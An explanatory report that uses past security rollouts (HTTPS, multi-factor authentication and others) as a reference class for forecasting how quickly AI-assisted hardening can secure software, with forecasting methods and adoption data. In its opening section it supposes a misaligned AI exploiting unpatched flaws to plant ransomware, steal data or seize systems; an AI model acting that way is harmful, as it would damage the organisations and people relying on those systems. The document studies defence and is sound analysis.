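# Past security technology rollouts as a guide to the speed of AI-driven hardening

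## Why use past rollouts to forecast AI-driven hardening, and how is their speed measured?

Hardening a computer system means changing it so that attacks on it fail or become much harder. Engineers do this by fixing flaws in code, replacing weak components or changing settings. In AI-driven hardening, AI systems do much of this work, including finding the flaws. This became practical in 2026, when AI models began to find flaws faster than people could repair them. That April, the AI company Anthropic launched a programme in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity within weeks.

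Attackers can use the same ability. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts that they will find and automatically exploit flaws to plant ransomware, steal data or take control of systems during hostilities, while defenders find and patch many of the same flaws. This raises the hardening question of whether defenders could secure the world's systems before some AI can exploit them at scale. The attacks might come from people who misuse an AI or from a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The distinction hardly matters for this question because both would get in through the same unfixed flaws.

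*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes that the US government spend $100 million on AI-assisted rewriting of widely used open-source libraries, with the aim of securing 100 million lines of code before 2030. The new code would be in Rust, a programming language that prevents most errors in how a program uses memory. The paper cites estimates that these errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in the code concerned. The essay *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* accepts that AI may favour defenders overall but argues that this "won't matter in the short term", because automated attacks will reach large numbers of targets that attackers previously ignored. Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve defences.

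Hardening takes time in two stages, because someone has to invent a fix and then the fix has to spread. A patch, a change to software that removes a flaw, protects a system only once somebody installs it there. By Anthropic's count, the company had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to the maintainers of open-source projects by 22 May 2026, and the maintainers had patched 75. The number patched was low partly because the maintainers still had time left. Coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling maintainers privately and giving them time before publication, allowed them 90 days, and that period had begun only recently. But several maintainers also said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The 75 patches still had to reach the machines that run the software.

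Suppose finding a flaw takes ten weeks and getting the patch onto nearly all affected machines takes two years. An AI that finds the flaw in one week cuts the total from 114 weeks to 105, a saving of 8%. In real cases, deployment can take an even larger share of the time. The internet's standards body published the specification for HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, in May 2000. Fifteen years later, only about 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used it, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

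### Forecasting from a reference class

Nobody has yet hardened the world's software with AI, so forecasters have no direct record to work from. They usually use a reference class instead, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can help forecast it.

The method comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) separates singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and author are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. People tend to rely on singular information, even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, to this neglect. A building opens on time only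 if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. They advised asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing the ways a plan might fail. This approach is now called the outside view. The time a security fix takes is easy to underestimate for the same reason, since people have to verify the flaw, write the patch, ship it and install it, and any of these steps can delay the fix.

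*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of joining a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The share of teams that gave up matters as much as the time the others took, because some security rollouts have stalled too, and a record of only finished projects would make every project look as if it will finish.

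Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for transport budgets. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For roads, the class held 172 completed projects. Four in five had overrun their budgets by 32% or less, so a planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overrun adds 32%, and a £100 million motorway is budgeted at £132 million. The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) sets out the same steps for roads there. The method was always harder to apply to software, and the British guidance gave additions for IT projects that ranged from 10% to 200%, with no probability distribution to support them.

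Flyvbjerg lets planners add less than the standard amount to their cost estimates only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the past projects. Similarly, someone who expects AI-driven hardening to beat the historical pace needs to name the delay that AI removes.

The details of the new case do still count, to the extent that such details have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky write the correction this way:

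forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and past outcomes. An editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000 should forecast 8,800 if ρ is 0.6, and only the average of 4,000 if ρ is zero. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve practice, but said that nobody had evaluated it systematically. Hardly anyone has a track record of predicting AI-driven hardening, so any value of ρ for those predictions is also a guess.

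A forecast made this way depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. Kahneman and Tversky recognized this from the outset. A book can be compared with others by its author, others on its topic or hardback novels in general, and the widest class gives the best statistics but the loosest comparison. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, because an event's probability can change with how it is classified. More data will not necessarily help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large number of predictions made together, but cannot solve it for an individual case such as AI-driven hardening.

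AI-driven hardening involves both a long run of software patches and the replacement of shared infrastructure, and forecasts of its speed vary widely depending on which one they are based on. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Anthropic's model had found, whereas replacing shared infrastructure has taken decades.

A class of five is also small. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) reserves the term "reference class" for larger samples of especially similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, the five rollouts below are closer to a set of analogies. They can show which speeds have occurred and suggest what produced them, but they cannot support a statement such as "an 80% chance of completion by 2035". Flyvbjerg also concedes that the right class is harder to choose when a technology is new, and that a forecast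 from precedent may miss an outcome that lies outside all precedents. Both limits apply with some force to AI, though whether AI-driven hardening is such an outcome is a separate dispute. The record is still useful because it offers, in Kahneman and Tversky's words, "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions".

### The five rollouts

- HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, protects it from alteration on the way, and lets the browser check that it has reached the site it meant to reach.
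- Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes people prove who they are in at least two ways, for example with a password and a code from a phone.
- DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, so that software can detect a forged answer.
- IPv6 gives the internet a vastly larger supply of numerical addresses than the older system, IPv4.
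- Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, rule out most of the errors in a program's use of memory that attackers exploit.

IPv6 is an addressing change and was never mainly a security measure. It belongs in the comparison as an example of infrastructure replacement, where many independent operators have to change equipment and settings while the old system keeps working. Some AI-driven hardening would require the same kind of replacement.

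### When the clock starts, and what the share is a share of

A rollout has no obvious start date, so its measured length depends on which event is counted as the beginning. The share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS reached the 95–99% range around 2020. The rollout took about twenty years if it began in May 2000, when the HTTPS specification appeared. It took about ten if it began in January 2010, when Google made HTTPS the default in Gmail and so showed that a very large site could run on it. It took a little over five if it began in August 2014, when Google announced that its search engine would rank HTTPS sites slightly higher, an early move in a concerted push for adoption.

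Each of these counts is valid, but a forecast should use the one whose starting point matches its own. The count from the specification includes years when hardly anyone was trying to deploy the technology, and the count from the push leaves out the years of preparation that made the push possible. If the forecast for AI-driven hardening starts in 2026, with tools available and large companies already at work, the count from the push is the closer match for the work those tools can do. A plan that needs a new standard, or hardware that nobody yet sells, should use the longer count from the specification.

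The denominator can matter even more. An adoption share is the fraction of some stated total that uses a technology, and for HTTPS the candidates for that total gave wildly different results on nearly the same day. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, collected these figures in February 2017:

| Total | Supports HTTPS | Sends visitors to HTTPS by default |
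|---|---|---|
| The 100 most visited websites, by Alexa's ranking | 87% | 23% |
| 100 popular websites outside Google | 54% | 44% |
| Alexa's list of about a million websites | 40% | 10% |
| About 101 million servers with IPv4 addresses | 10% | no figure |

HTTPS adoption was therefore either nearly complete or barely begun, depending on the measure. Even the two lists of a hundred sites disagree, with Alexa's higher in the first column and lower in the second. Google owned twenty of the sites on Alexa's list. All twenty supported HTTPS, which raised the figure in the first column, but they sent arriving visitors through an unencrypted redirect, which disqualified them from the second.

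Counting page loads in people's browsers avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who visit the same nine unencrypted pages from an encrypted page of search results. Alice opens each page in a new tab, so only one of her ten page loads (10%) uses HTTPS. Bob returns to the results page and reloads it before each new visit, so 50% of his page loads use HTTPS. Network traffic is no more reliable a measure. The paper cites a 2014 study of a residential internet provider in which HTTPS accounted for 13.8% of download volume but 44.3% of connections.

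Forecasts also depend on which sites are counted. In 2017 Felt and colleagues predicted that top websites would be almost entirely HTTPS within a year and a half. They expected the long tail, the many small, old or neglected sites that adopt last or never, to take five more years unless a tool, hosting service or outreach effort brought a breakthrough.

For the hardening question, the denominators that make adoption look lowest deserve the most weight. Page loads count a popular site millions of times and a forgotten server hardly at all, which is sensible for measuring what an ordinary user meets in a day. But an attacker with cheap automation can try the forgotten servers too, and one weak machine may be enough to get into a network. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that people browsing the web are still exposed after most sites have switched, because an attacker needs only one insecure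 page load.

### Speed on an S-curve

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they overrun. Rollouts need a similar common unit because some are measured in page loads and others in user accounts or lines of code. They can all be compared by the share that has switched to the new technology. Speed is usually measured by the 10-to-90 time, which is how long that share takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

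Few rollouts come with a clean reading at both 10% and 90%, so one has to estimate the time from whatever readings exist. The standard tool is the S-curve. Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up as the technology reaches new users, and slows again as few are left to convert. The simplest curve of this shape is the logistic, and it has a convenient property. Write p for the adoption share. The odds of adoption are p/(1−p), so a share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year, which means that their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises in a straight line. Two readings, p1 and then p2, fix the slope of that line:

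g = [ln(p2/(1−p2)) − ln(p1/(1−p1))] / years between the readings

At 10% the log-odds are −2.197 and at 90% they are +2.197, a distance of 4.39. Hence:

10-to-90 time = 4.39 / g

For example, the HTTPS share of Chrome page loads can be taken as 40% in 2015 and 95% in 2020, both within the ranges that Thompson and colleagues give. The log-odds rose from ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41, to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Dividing this increase of 3.35 by five years gives g of about 0.67, so the odds of a page load using HTTPS nearly doubled each year. Dividing 4.39 by 0.67 gives a 10-to-90 time of about 6.6 years.

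The decimals suggest more precision than the data support. Thompson and colleagues put the HTTPS share of page loads at around 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. The slowest pairing, 45% to 95%, gives 7.0 years, and the fastest, 30% to 99%, gives 4.0. Most of that difference comes from the top end. In log-odds, the step from 95% to 99% is as large as the step from 40% to 78%, so a small disagreement about the last few points changes the result substantially. The formula also extrapolates to years before 2015, implying that HTTPS passed 10% of page loads in about 2012, which these figures cannot confirm.

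Plateaus are a bigger problem. If HTTPS had stayed on its 2015–2020 curve, it would have reached 99.8% of page loads by 2025. But Thompson and colleagues report that progress largely levelled off after 2020, and in October 2025 the share was 95% on Windows and 84% on Linux. Much of the remainder came from private sites, such as office intranets and the settings pages of home routers, for which certificates are hard to get. Excluding those sites, the share was 98% on Windows and nearly 97% on Linux, but even 2% unencrypted is about ten times what the curve predicts. Using a reading from the plateau also distorts the speed estimate. Calculating from 40% in 2015 and the Windows figure of 95% in 2025 doubles the 10-to-90 time to about 13 years, although the climb itself was no slower.

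Some technologies gain a roughly constant number of percentage points each year rather than following an S-curve. One that gains three points a year takes about 27 years to go from 10% to 90%, but the formula gives 20 years if the two readings are 10% and 25%, and 36 years if they are 40% and 55%. Points per year is a better summary of such a rollout.

Estimates of 10-to-90 time can also fail because adoption stalls. A technology that climbs from 5% to 15% in four years has an estimated 10-to-90 time of about 14.5 years. If it then sticks at 30%, it will never reach 90%, and the early readings could not have shown this. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of climate policy for cars, says that determining the timescale of a logistic curve requires data from beyond its midpoint, but forecasters mostly want the timescale before then. *Exploring the relationship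 between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) adds that a single slope gives only an average speed for the whole process, and that the estimate becomes unreliable when the data are partial or depart from the logistic shape. It instead measures the time between fixed levels, such as 10% to 30% and 30% to 50%. This needs more readings but assumes nothing about where the curve will end. For a technology still below half of its total, a 10-to-90 time from the formula is a projection, and the dated readings behind it are firmer evidence.

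## Why did HTTPS spread so quickly after 2015?

HTTPS protects a web connection from anyone on the network between the browser and the site, such as a wifi operator, an internet provider or a government. They cannot read the pages, but they can usually still see which site a person visits and how much data passes, as Felt and colleagues note. HTTPS also does not protect against flaws in the site's own code.

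### What a site had to do

All major browsers and web servers had supported HTTPS for many years before 2015, so nobody had to invent or install a new protocol. But each site's operator had to decide to turn it on, which took some work. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, a 2018 study by Mirian, Thompson and colleagues at Google and the University of California, San Diego, describes the steps. The operator needed a certificate, a signed file confirming that the server controls its domain name. Certificate authorities, which browsers trust to check this, issue the certificates. The operator then had to set up the server to use the certificate and replace it before it expired.

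Content that a site loaded from other companies had to switch to HTTPS too. A modern page pulls in images, scripts and advertisements from other companies' servers, and a browser may refuse to load any that arrive unencrypted on an encrypted page. Felt and colleagues counted 262 requests to 41 separate sources on the home page of the *Washington Post*. A site that depended on advertising therefore could not switch cleanly until its advertising networks had switched.

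### Two slow decades

The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS around 1994, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Twenty years later, most page loads still didn't use it. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019), a paper by the founders and engineers of a free certificate authority, attributes much of this to the price and trouble of certificates. In 2015 the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain name and $766 for a domain and all its subdomains. One company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. That became a problem in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed servers' secret keys and many sites had to cancel their certificates at once.

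Certificates were also hard to install and maintain. In usability studies, administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and they had to do it again every year or so. Operators let about 20% of certificates lapse before renewing them. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and that about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Operators also had to make sure their machines could handle the extra load of encryption, although Aas and colleagues report that modern versions add very little in typical use. All of this fell to the operator, while most of the benefit went to visitors.

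### What changed between 2013 and 2018

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, that revealed mass interception of internet traffic. Felt and colleagues date the industry's joint push for HTTPS to the period when surveillance and tampering became public knowledge. Their examples are cases of tampering from 2014 and 2015, such as the phone company Verizon adding tracking codes to its customers' web traffic. These revelations gave large companies a reason to encrypt pages that carried no payments or passwords. But they cannot explain the whole effort, because two groups, one at Mozilla and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had been working on free, automated certificates since 2012. The groups joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story.

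In August 2014, Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search ranking, which gave site owners a commercial reason to switch. Google called this "a very lightweight signal", so the announcement may have influenced owners more than any change in their sites' positions. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, a 2025 study from Mozilla, says only that Google's preference for HTTPS "presumably" helped.

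#### Free certificates without human work

The two groups that had merged in 2013 announced their certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, in November 2014 and opened it to the public on 3 December 2015. It charges nothing, and software does all the work at both ends. In the most common method, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A program on the web server creates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt.
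2. The program sends a list of the domain names it wants a certificate for.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code for each name.
4. The program puts the code in a file at an agreed address on the site.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the code is there, whoever made the request must control the site.
6. The program sends a final signing request, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

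To renew a certificate, the program automatically requests a new one before the old one expires. Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, partly to push operators to automate renewal, since few people want to do it by hand every quarter. This seems to have worked, as only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired.

Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt's zero price and its automation depended on each other. A certificate authority that gives away millions of certificates cannot afford staff to check each one. Charging sites would disrupt automatic renewal, because a renewal fails when the credit card on file expires. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names.

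A new certificate authority normally waits years before most devices in use recognise it. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait through an October 2014 agreement with IdenTrust, an established authority that vouched for it. Its certificates therefore worked in nearly every existing browser from the first day.

#### Switching sites in bulk

Many small sites run on a hosting company's machines, and their owners may have no access to the HTTPS settings. Before Let's Encrypt, some of these companies offered no way to turn HTTPS on, and others expected customers to buy and upload a certificate themselves. Once certificates were free and available through software, a host could obtain them for all its customers without the customers having to do anything. By 2019 around 200 hosting providers had built this in, including WordPress, Squarespace and OVH. One network serving hosting brands such as Bluehost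 and HostGator had nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of the publicly reachable total.

Content delivery networks, which sit in front of websites and pass their pages on to visitors, could do the same. Cloudflare, one of the largest, began giving its customers free certificates in September 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened.

#### Pressure from browsers

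Browser makers also began to withhold features from unencrypted pages. Chrome and Firefox restricted service workers, which let a site work offline, to HTTPS. In April 2016 Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages the user's location. Sites that relied on such features had to switch to HTTPS or lose them.

Browsers then added warnings. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started to warn people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages. Chrome extended its "Not secure" label that October to any unencrypted page on which the user typed something, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages. Visitors may not have paid much attention. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people can overlook such labels. If the labels sped up adoption, they may have done so mainly by embarrassing site owners.

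### Which cause mattered most?

Felt and colleagues showed how fast HTTPS was growing but had less evidence to explain why. They combined usage reports from Chrome and Firefox with scans of websites and records of traffic on a Japanese internet link. By February 2017, most desktop browsing used HTTPS, after a rise of more than ten percentage points in 2016 alone. Among 100 popular sites outside Google, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Growth was slower among less popular sites. On Alexa's list of about a million sites, the share that supported HTTPS rose from 30% to 40% in ten months, and the share that used it by default rose from 5% to 10%.

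The study attributes the growth among top sites to public demand and to features that browsers had reserved for HTTPS, and the growth among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These are the judgements of people who knew the field well, several of whom worked on the browsers concerned. But the study cannot test them, because it did not compare sites exposed to one of these influences with similar sites that were not.

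Mirian and colleagues also examined which kinds of site had switched. On 31 August 2017 they scanned the million sites on Alexa's list and found that about 60% of the 10,000 most popular supported HTTPS, against 45% of the remaining 990,000. They then used a measure called mutual information to test several characteristics that might predict adoption. Scores range from 0, when a characteristic gives no information about whether a site has HTTPS, to 1, when it is enough to tell with certainty.

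A site's age was a poor predictor of whether it used HTTPS. In the largest sample, which used the creation dates of nearly 200,000 domains, the score for long-tail sites was 0.003. Hand-checked samples of 100 sites gave scores of up to 0.24, but chance alone inflates this measure in small samples. HTTPS was therefore not going to spread simply because new sites replaced old ones. The make of server software had almost no predictive value either, even though Let's Encrypt's setup program worked with only some makes.

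The choice of hosting company made a large difference. Among long-tail sites, 81% of those on Cloudflare had working HTTPS, compared with 24% of those on GoDaddy and 25% of those that ran their own servers. To see why, Mirian and colleagues signed up as ordinary customers at eight providers. Cloudflare turned HTTPS on automatically and for free. GoDaddy's cheapest website builder did not offer it, and some of its other services charged extra for it. OVH also turned HTTPS on automatically for new sites but reached only 49%, so automation does not explain the whole difference. The researchers calculated that if the 20 largest long-tail hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, long-tail adoption would reach 69%.

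Price also mattered, at least to small sites. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, supplied 17% of certificates on long-tail sites but only 4% of those on popular sites. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29% of long-tail sites and about 8% of popular sites switched to Let's Encrypt.

These findings are all correlations. Owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare because it offers HTTPS, in which case the host did not cause the adoption. That seems less likely for customers of a cheap shared host who never chose any security setting, but the study cannot rule it out.

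Let's Encrypt's own figures suggest that its certificates explain only a small part of the rise in page loads over HTTPS. In 2019 it had issued more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, yet they secured under 4% of the full HTTPS connections made by users of Firefox's test version. None of Alexa's top 100 sites used one until that year. Among the long-lived popular sites that did use Let's Encrypt, three quarters already had a certificate from another authority, so they were switching to a cheaper supplier rather than adopting HTTPS for the first time. Its indirect effect may have been larger, since a free rival gives other companies a reason to include certificates in their own services.

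Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed on Alexa's list from 2015 to 2019:

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2015 | 62,142 | not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of sites without HTTPS was already falling before Let's Encrypt could have had much effect. It then fell by about 600 a month during Let's Encrypt's first full year, the slowest stretch in the table, and by about 1,700 a month from February 2017 to January 2018. The faster period began just after browsers introduced the first password warnings. This timing fits the idea that free certificates made switching easy and browser pressure pushed owners to do it. It also fits the simpler explanation that hosts needed a year or so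 to build Let's Encrypt into their systems. Sites that stay on a popularity list for over three years are unusually well run, so the pattern may not hold for the wider web.

The causes are also hard to separate because they reinforced one another. Browser makers did not want to show warnings on most pages, because people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time. They therefore waited for adoption to grow before tightening the rules, and the tighter rules then encouraged more adoption. Even with a perfect record of dates, we could not tell how much of the later growth would have happened without the warnings. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list most of the same factors and decline to choose between them.

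The evidence supports different explanations for large and small sites. A fairly small number of large sites account for much of desktop browsing, and their decisions produced most of the rise in page loads over HTTPS. Free certificates and automatic setup by hosts probably produced much of the rise in the number of sites using HTTPS. No published measurement isolates the effect of the Snowden documents, the search ranking boost for HTTPS sites, or the browser warnings.

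Sites that adopted HTTPS hardly ever gave it up, which also helped its use grow. Mirian and colleagues tracked sites whose certificates came up for renewal between August and December 2017 and found that fewer than 0.1% failed to renew.

### The plateau and what remains

HTTPS's share of page loads in Chrome levelled off around 2020 at 95–99%. Other counts follow the same pattern. ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, reported a rise from 39% to over 80% of page loads worldwide in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates. The share in Firefox's long-running series, which somewhat undercounts HTTPS, doubled between 2016 and 2019, then flattened, and was just above 80% at the end of 2024.

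Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that HTTPS growth slowed because more people in poorer countries came online. Their figures show a regional gap. In early 2025, HTTPS carried 96.8% of Firefox page loads in North America, 80.5% in Africa, and only 51.2% in Sudan. But such gaps can close. In 2017 the typical Firefox user in South Korea loaded 33% of pages over HTTPS, and by 2025 the country's share was 91.2%.

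Most of the remaining unencrypted page loads go to private addresses, which belong to devices on the user's own network. In a month of data from over 140 million Firefox users, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 5.5% of page loads went unencrypted to these devices and 2.4% to public sites. A typical example is a home router's settings page. Its address is often 192.168.0.1, which millions of other routers also use, so nobody owns it and no certificate authority can certify it. These connections are less dangerous because an attacker has to be on the same local network to interfere with them.

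Local devices have also slowed the move to HTTPS on some public sites. A manufacturer may run a public web page that sends settings to a device in the customer's home. If that page used HTTPS, the browser would block its unencrypted messages to the device, so manufacturers have kept such pages on HTTP. Thompson and colleagues describe a recent fix, in which Chrome asks the user to let the page reach the local network and allows the messages if the user agrees.

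Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic to public sites consists of redirects. Someone follows an old "http" link, and the site immediately sends the browser to its HTTPS version. The user sees only a secure page, but the first request was unencrypted, so an attacker could have sent the browser somewhere else. The site's owner may not have noticed either. When Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads, it found that many of them had never given switching any attention, although it was not especially hard for them.

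Free certificates do not help old sites that nobody maintains, because no one is there to install them. Kerschbaumer and colleagues oppose blocking such sites outright, since that would make valuable content permanently inaccessible. They suggest that browsers might refuse unencrypted connections only to newly created sites, though they concede that browsers have no reliable way to tell how old a site is.

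### Chrome's change of default in October 2026

Voluntary settings had done little to reduce this remainder. About two million Firefox users have ever turned on a mode that asks before making any unencrypted connection, and around a third of them later turned it off. Chrome had offered a similar option, "Always Use Secure Connections", since 2022.

In October 2025 Google announced that it would turn this option on for everyone a year later, with the release of Chrome 154. It kept to that schedule, and on 21 October 2026 DeBlasio and colleagues reported that the setting was on by default for all users, after an earlier launch for people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. The change covers both computers and phones (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

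Chrome now tries HTTPS first and asks permission before it connects to a public site without it. The old label appeared only after the connection, when an attacker might already have read or altered the data. Users can still reach unencrypted sites by clicking through the warning or turning the setting off. Private addresses are exempt. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that Chrome asks again about an approved site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks.

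This step was bearable because HTTPS adoption was already high. In early data from the rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same warning would have appeared far more often. According to Pogorelec, Google believes Chrome is the first browser to show such warnings by default and expects them to become rarer as more sites switch to HTTPS.

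Google's next demand on site owners came within weeks and gave them much less time. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key, a common type of signing key, as part of a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Visitors to sites that have not replaced those certificates by then will see a full-page warning.

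## How fast has multi-factor authentication spread, and what do requirements add?

In many break-ins, the attacker signs in with a password that someone chose badly, reused or typed into a fake website, and doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides the password, such as the owner's phone or fingerprint, so a stolen password is not enough. Hosting companies turned on HTTPS for their customers, but they cannot do the same with MFA because each person has to register a device or phone number and then use it.

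### Codes, apps, keys and passkeys

The oldest widespread form of multi-factor authentication sends a code to the user's phone by text message or voice call. An attacker can get the code by persuading the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. An authenticator app avoids the phone company by either generating short-lived codes on the phone or showing a notification that asks the user to approve the sign-in.

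Codes from either source are vulnerable to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into handing over their details. In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, for example, an employee follows a link to a copy of the company's login page and enters a password. The fake site passes the password to the real site, which sends the employee a code. The employee enters the code on the fake site, which forwards that too. The real site then issues a session token, which keeps a browser signed in, and the attacker captures it.

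Hardware keys and passkeys defeat phishing by replacing the sign-in code with a digital signature. A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, and a passkey does the same job using a phone, a computer or a password manager. At registration, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that website and gives it only the public key. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random number, and the device signs it with the private key after the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN. The browser requests a signature only for the address of the site it is visiting. A fake site has a different address, so it cannot get a signature that the real site would accept.

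### How much protection does it give?

The most detailed measurement comes from a team at Microsoft. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied work accounts in the company's cloud directory. They could not simply count break-ins, since many victims change their password and tell nobody. Instead they borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to estimate drug use. Specialists reviewed accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with MFA and 15,195 on accounts without it. The team then used random samples to estimate how small a part of all break-ins these reviews had caught, and scaled up:

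| | Confirmed break-ins | Estimated share caught | Estimated total | Share of accounts broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 2.2–3.0% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 0.18–0.26% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%. Much of that figure depends on the scaling, because the confirmed break-ins differ only tenfold while the estimated totals differ more than a hundredfold. Taking the least favourable end of both ranges still gives about 98.9%. A bigger problem is that MFA was not assigned at random, and organisations that turn it on probably take other precautions too.

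A second test in the same study is less exposed to both problems. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, 7,861 had MFA and attackers had demonstrably tried to enter them with the right password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attempts. Its failure rate was just under 1% with Microsoft's app and only 1.66% with text messages, the weakest common form of MFA.

Extra sign-in checks are less effective against attackers who choose their victims. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which these checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

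### Adoption where customers could choose

The longest public record covers Microsoft's Entra ID (called Azure Active Directory until 2023), the directory service that handles sign-ins for organisations using Microsoft's cloud. Its figures count different things. Cimpanu's *Microsoft says MFA adoption remains low, only 22% among enterprise customers* and ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate* both report a share of customers. Two other figures come from Alex Weinert, then the Microsoft vice-president in charge of Entra ID's security, and Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts* cautions that even these may not be comparable with each other. The latest figure, from Patel (2025), *Synced passkeys and high assurance account recovery*, is a count of users. Okta, which sells sign-in services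 to employers, counts individual workers, as Liu (2025) explains in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*.

| Date | Share using MFA | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | Microsoft directory customers | Cimpanu |
| September 2022 | 26.6% | Microsoft directory accounts | Practical 365 |
| February 2024 | 38% | Microsoft directory users active in a month | Practical 365 |
| 2024 | 41% | Microsoft enterprise customers | ITPro |
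| January 2025 | 70% | Workers signing in through Okta in a month | Liu |
| December 2025 | "almost half" | Microsoft directory users | Patel |

If Weinert's two figures count the same thing, adoption grew by about eight percentage points a year between them. If "almost half" means 48%, growth then slowed to five or six points a year. The log-odds formula used earlier for HTTPS gives about 12 years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% based on Weinert's figures alone, and about 15 years if the calculation runs to December 2025. The HTTPS figure was 6.6 years. Both MFA estimates are projections, because the share was still below half. At the recent pace, Microsoft's stated goal of over 80% is more than five years away.

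Figures for MFA use can differ depending on what counts as use. Dividing Meyer and colleagues' estimated number of break-ins by their break-in rates implies that about half of all directory accounts had MFA set up in mid-2022, roughly twice Weinert's share for that September. One possible reason for the gap is that people can register a second factor and then rarely or never have to use it.

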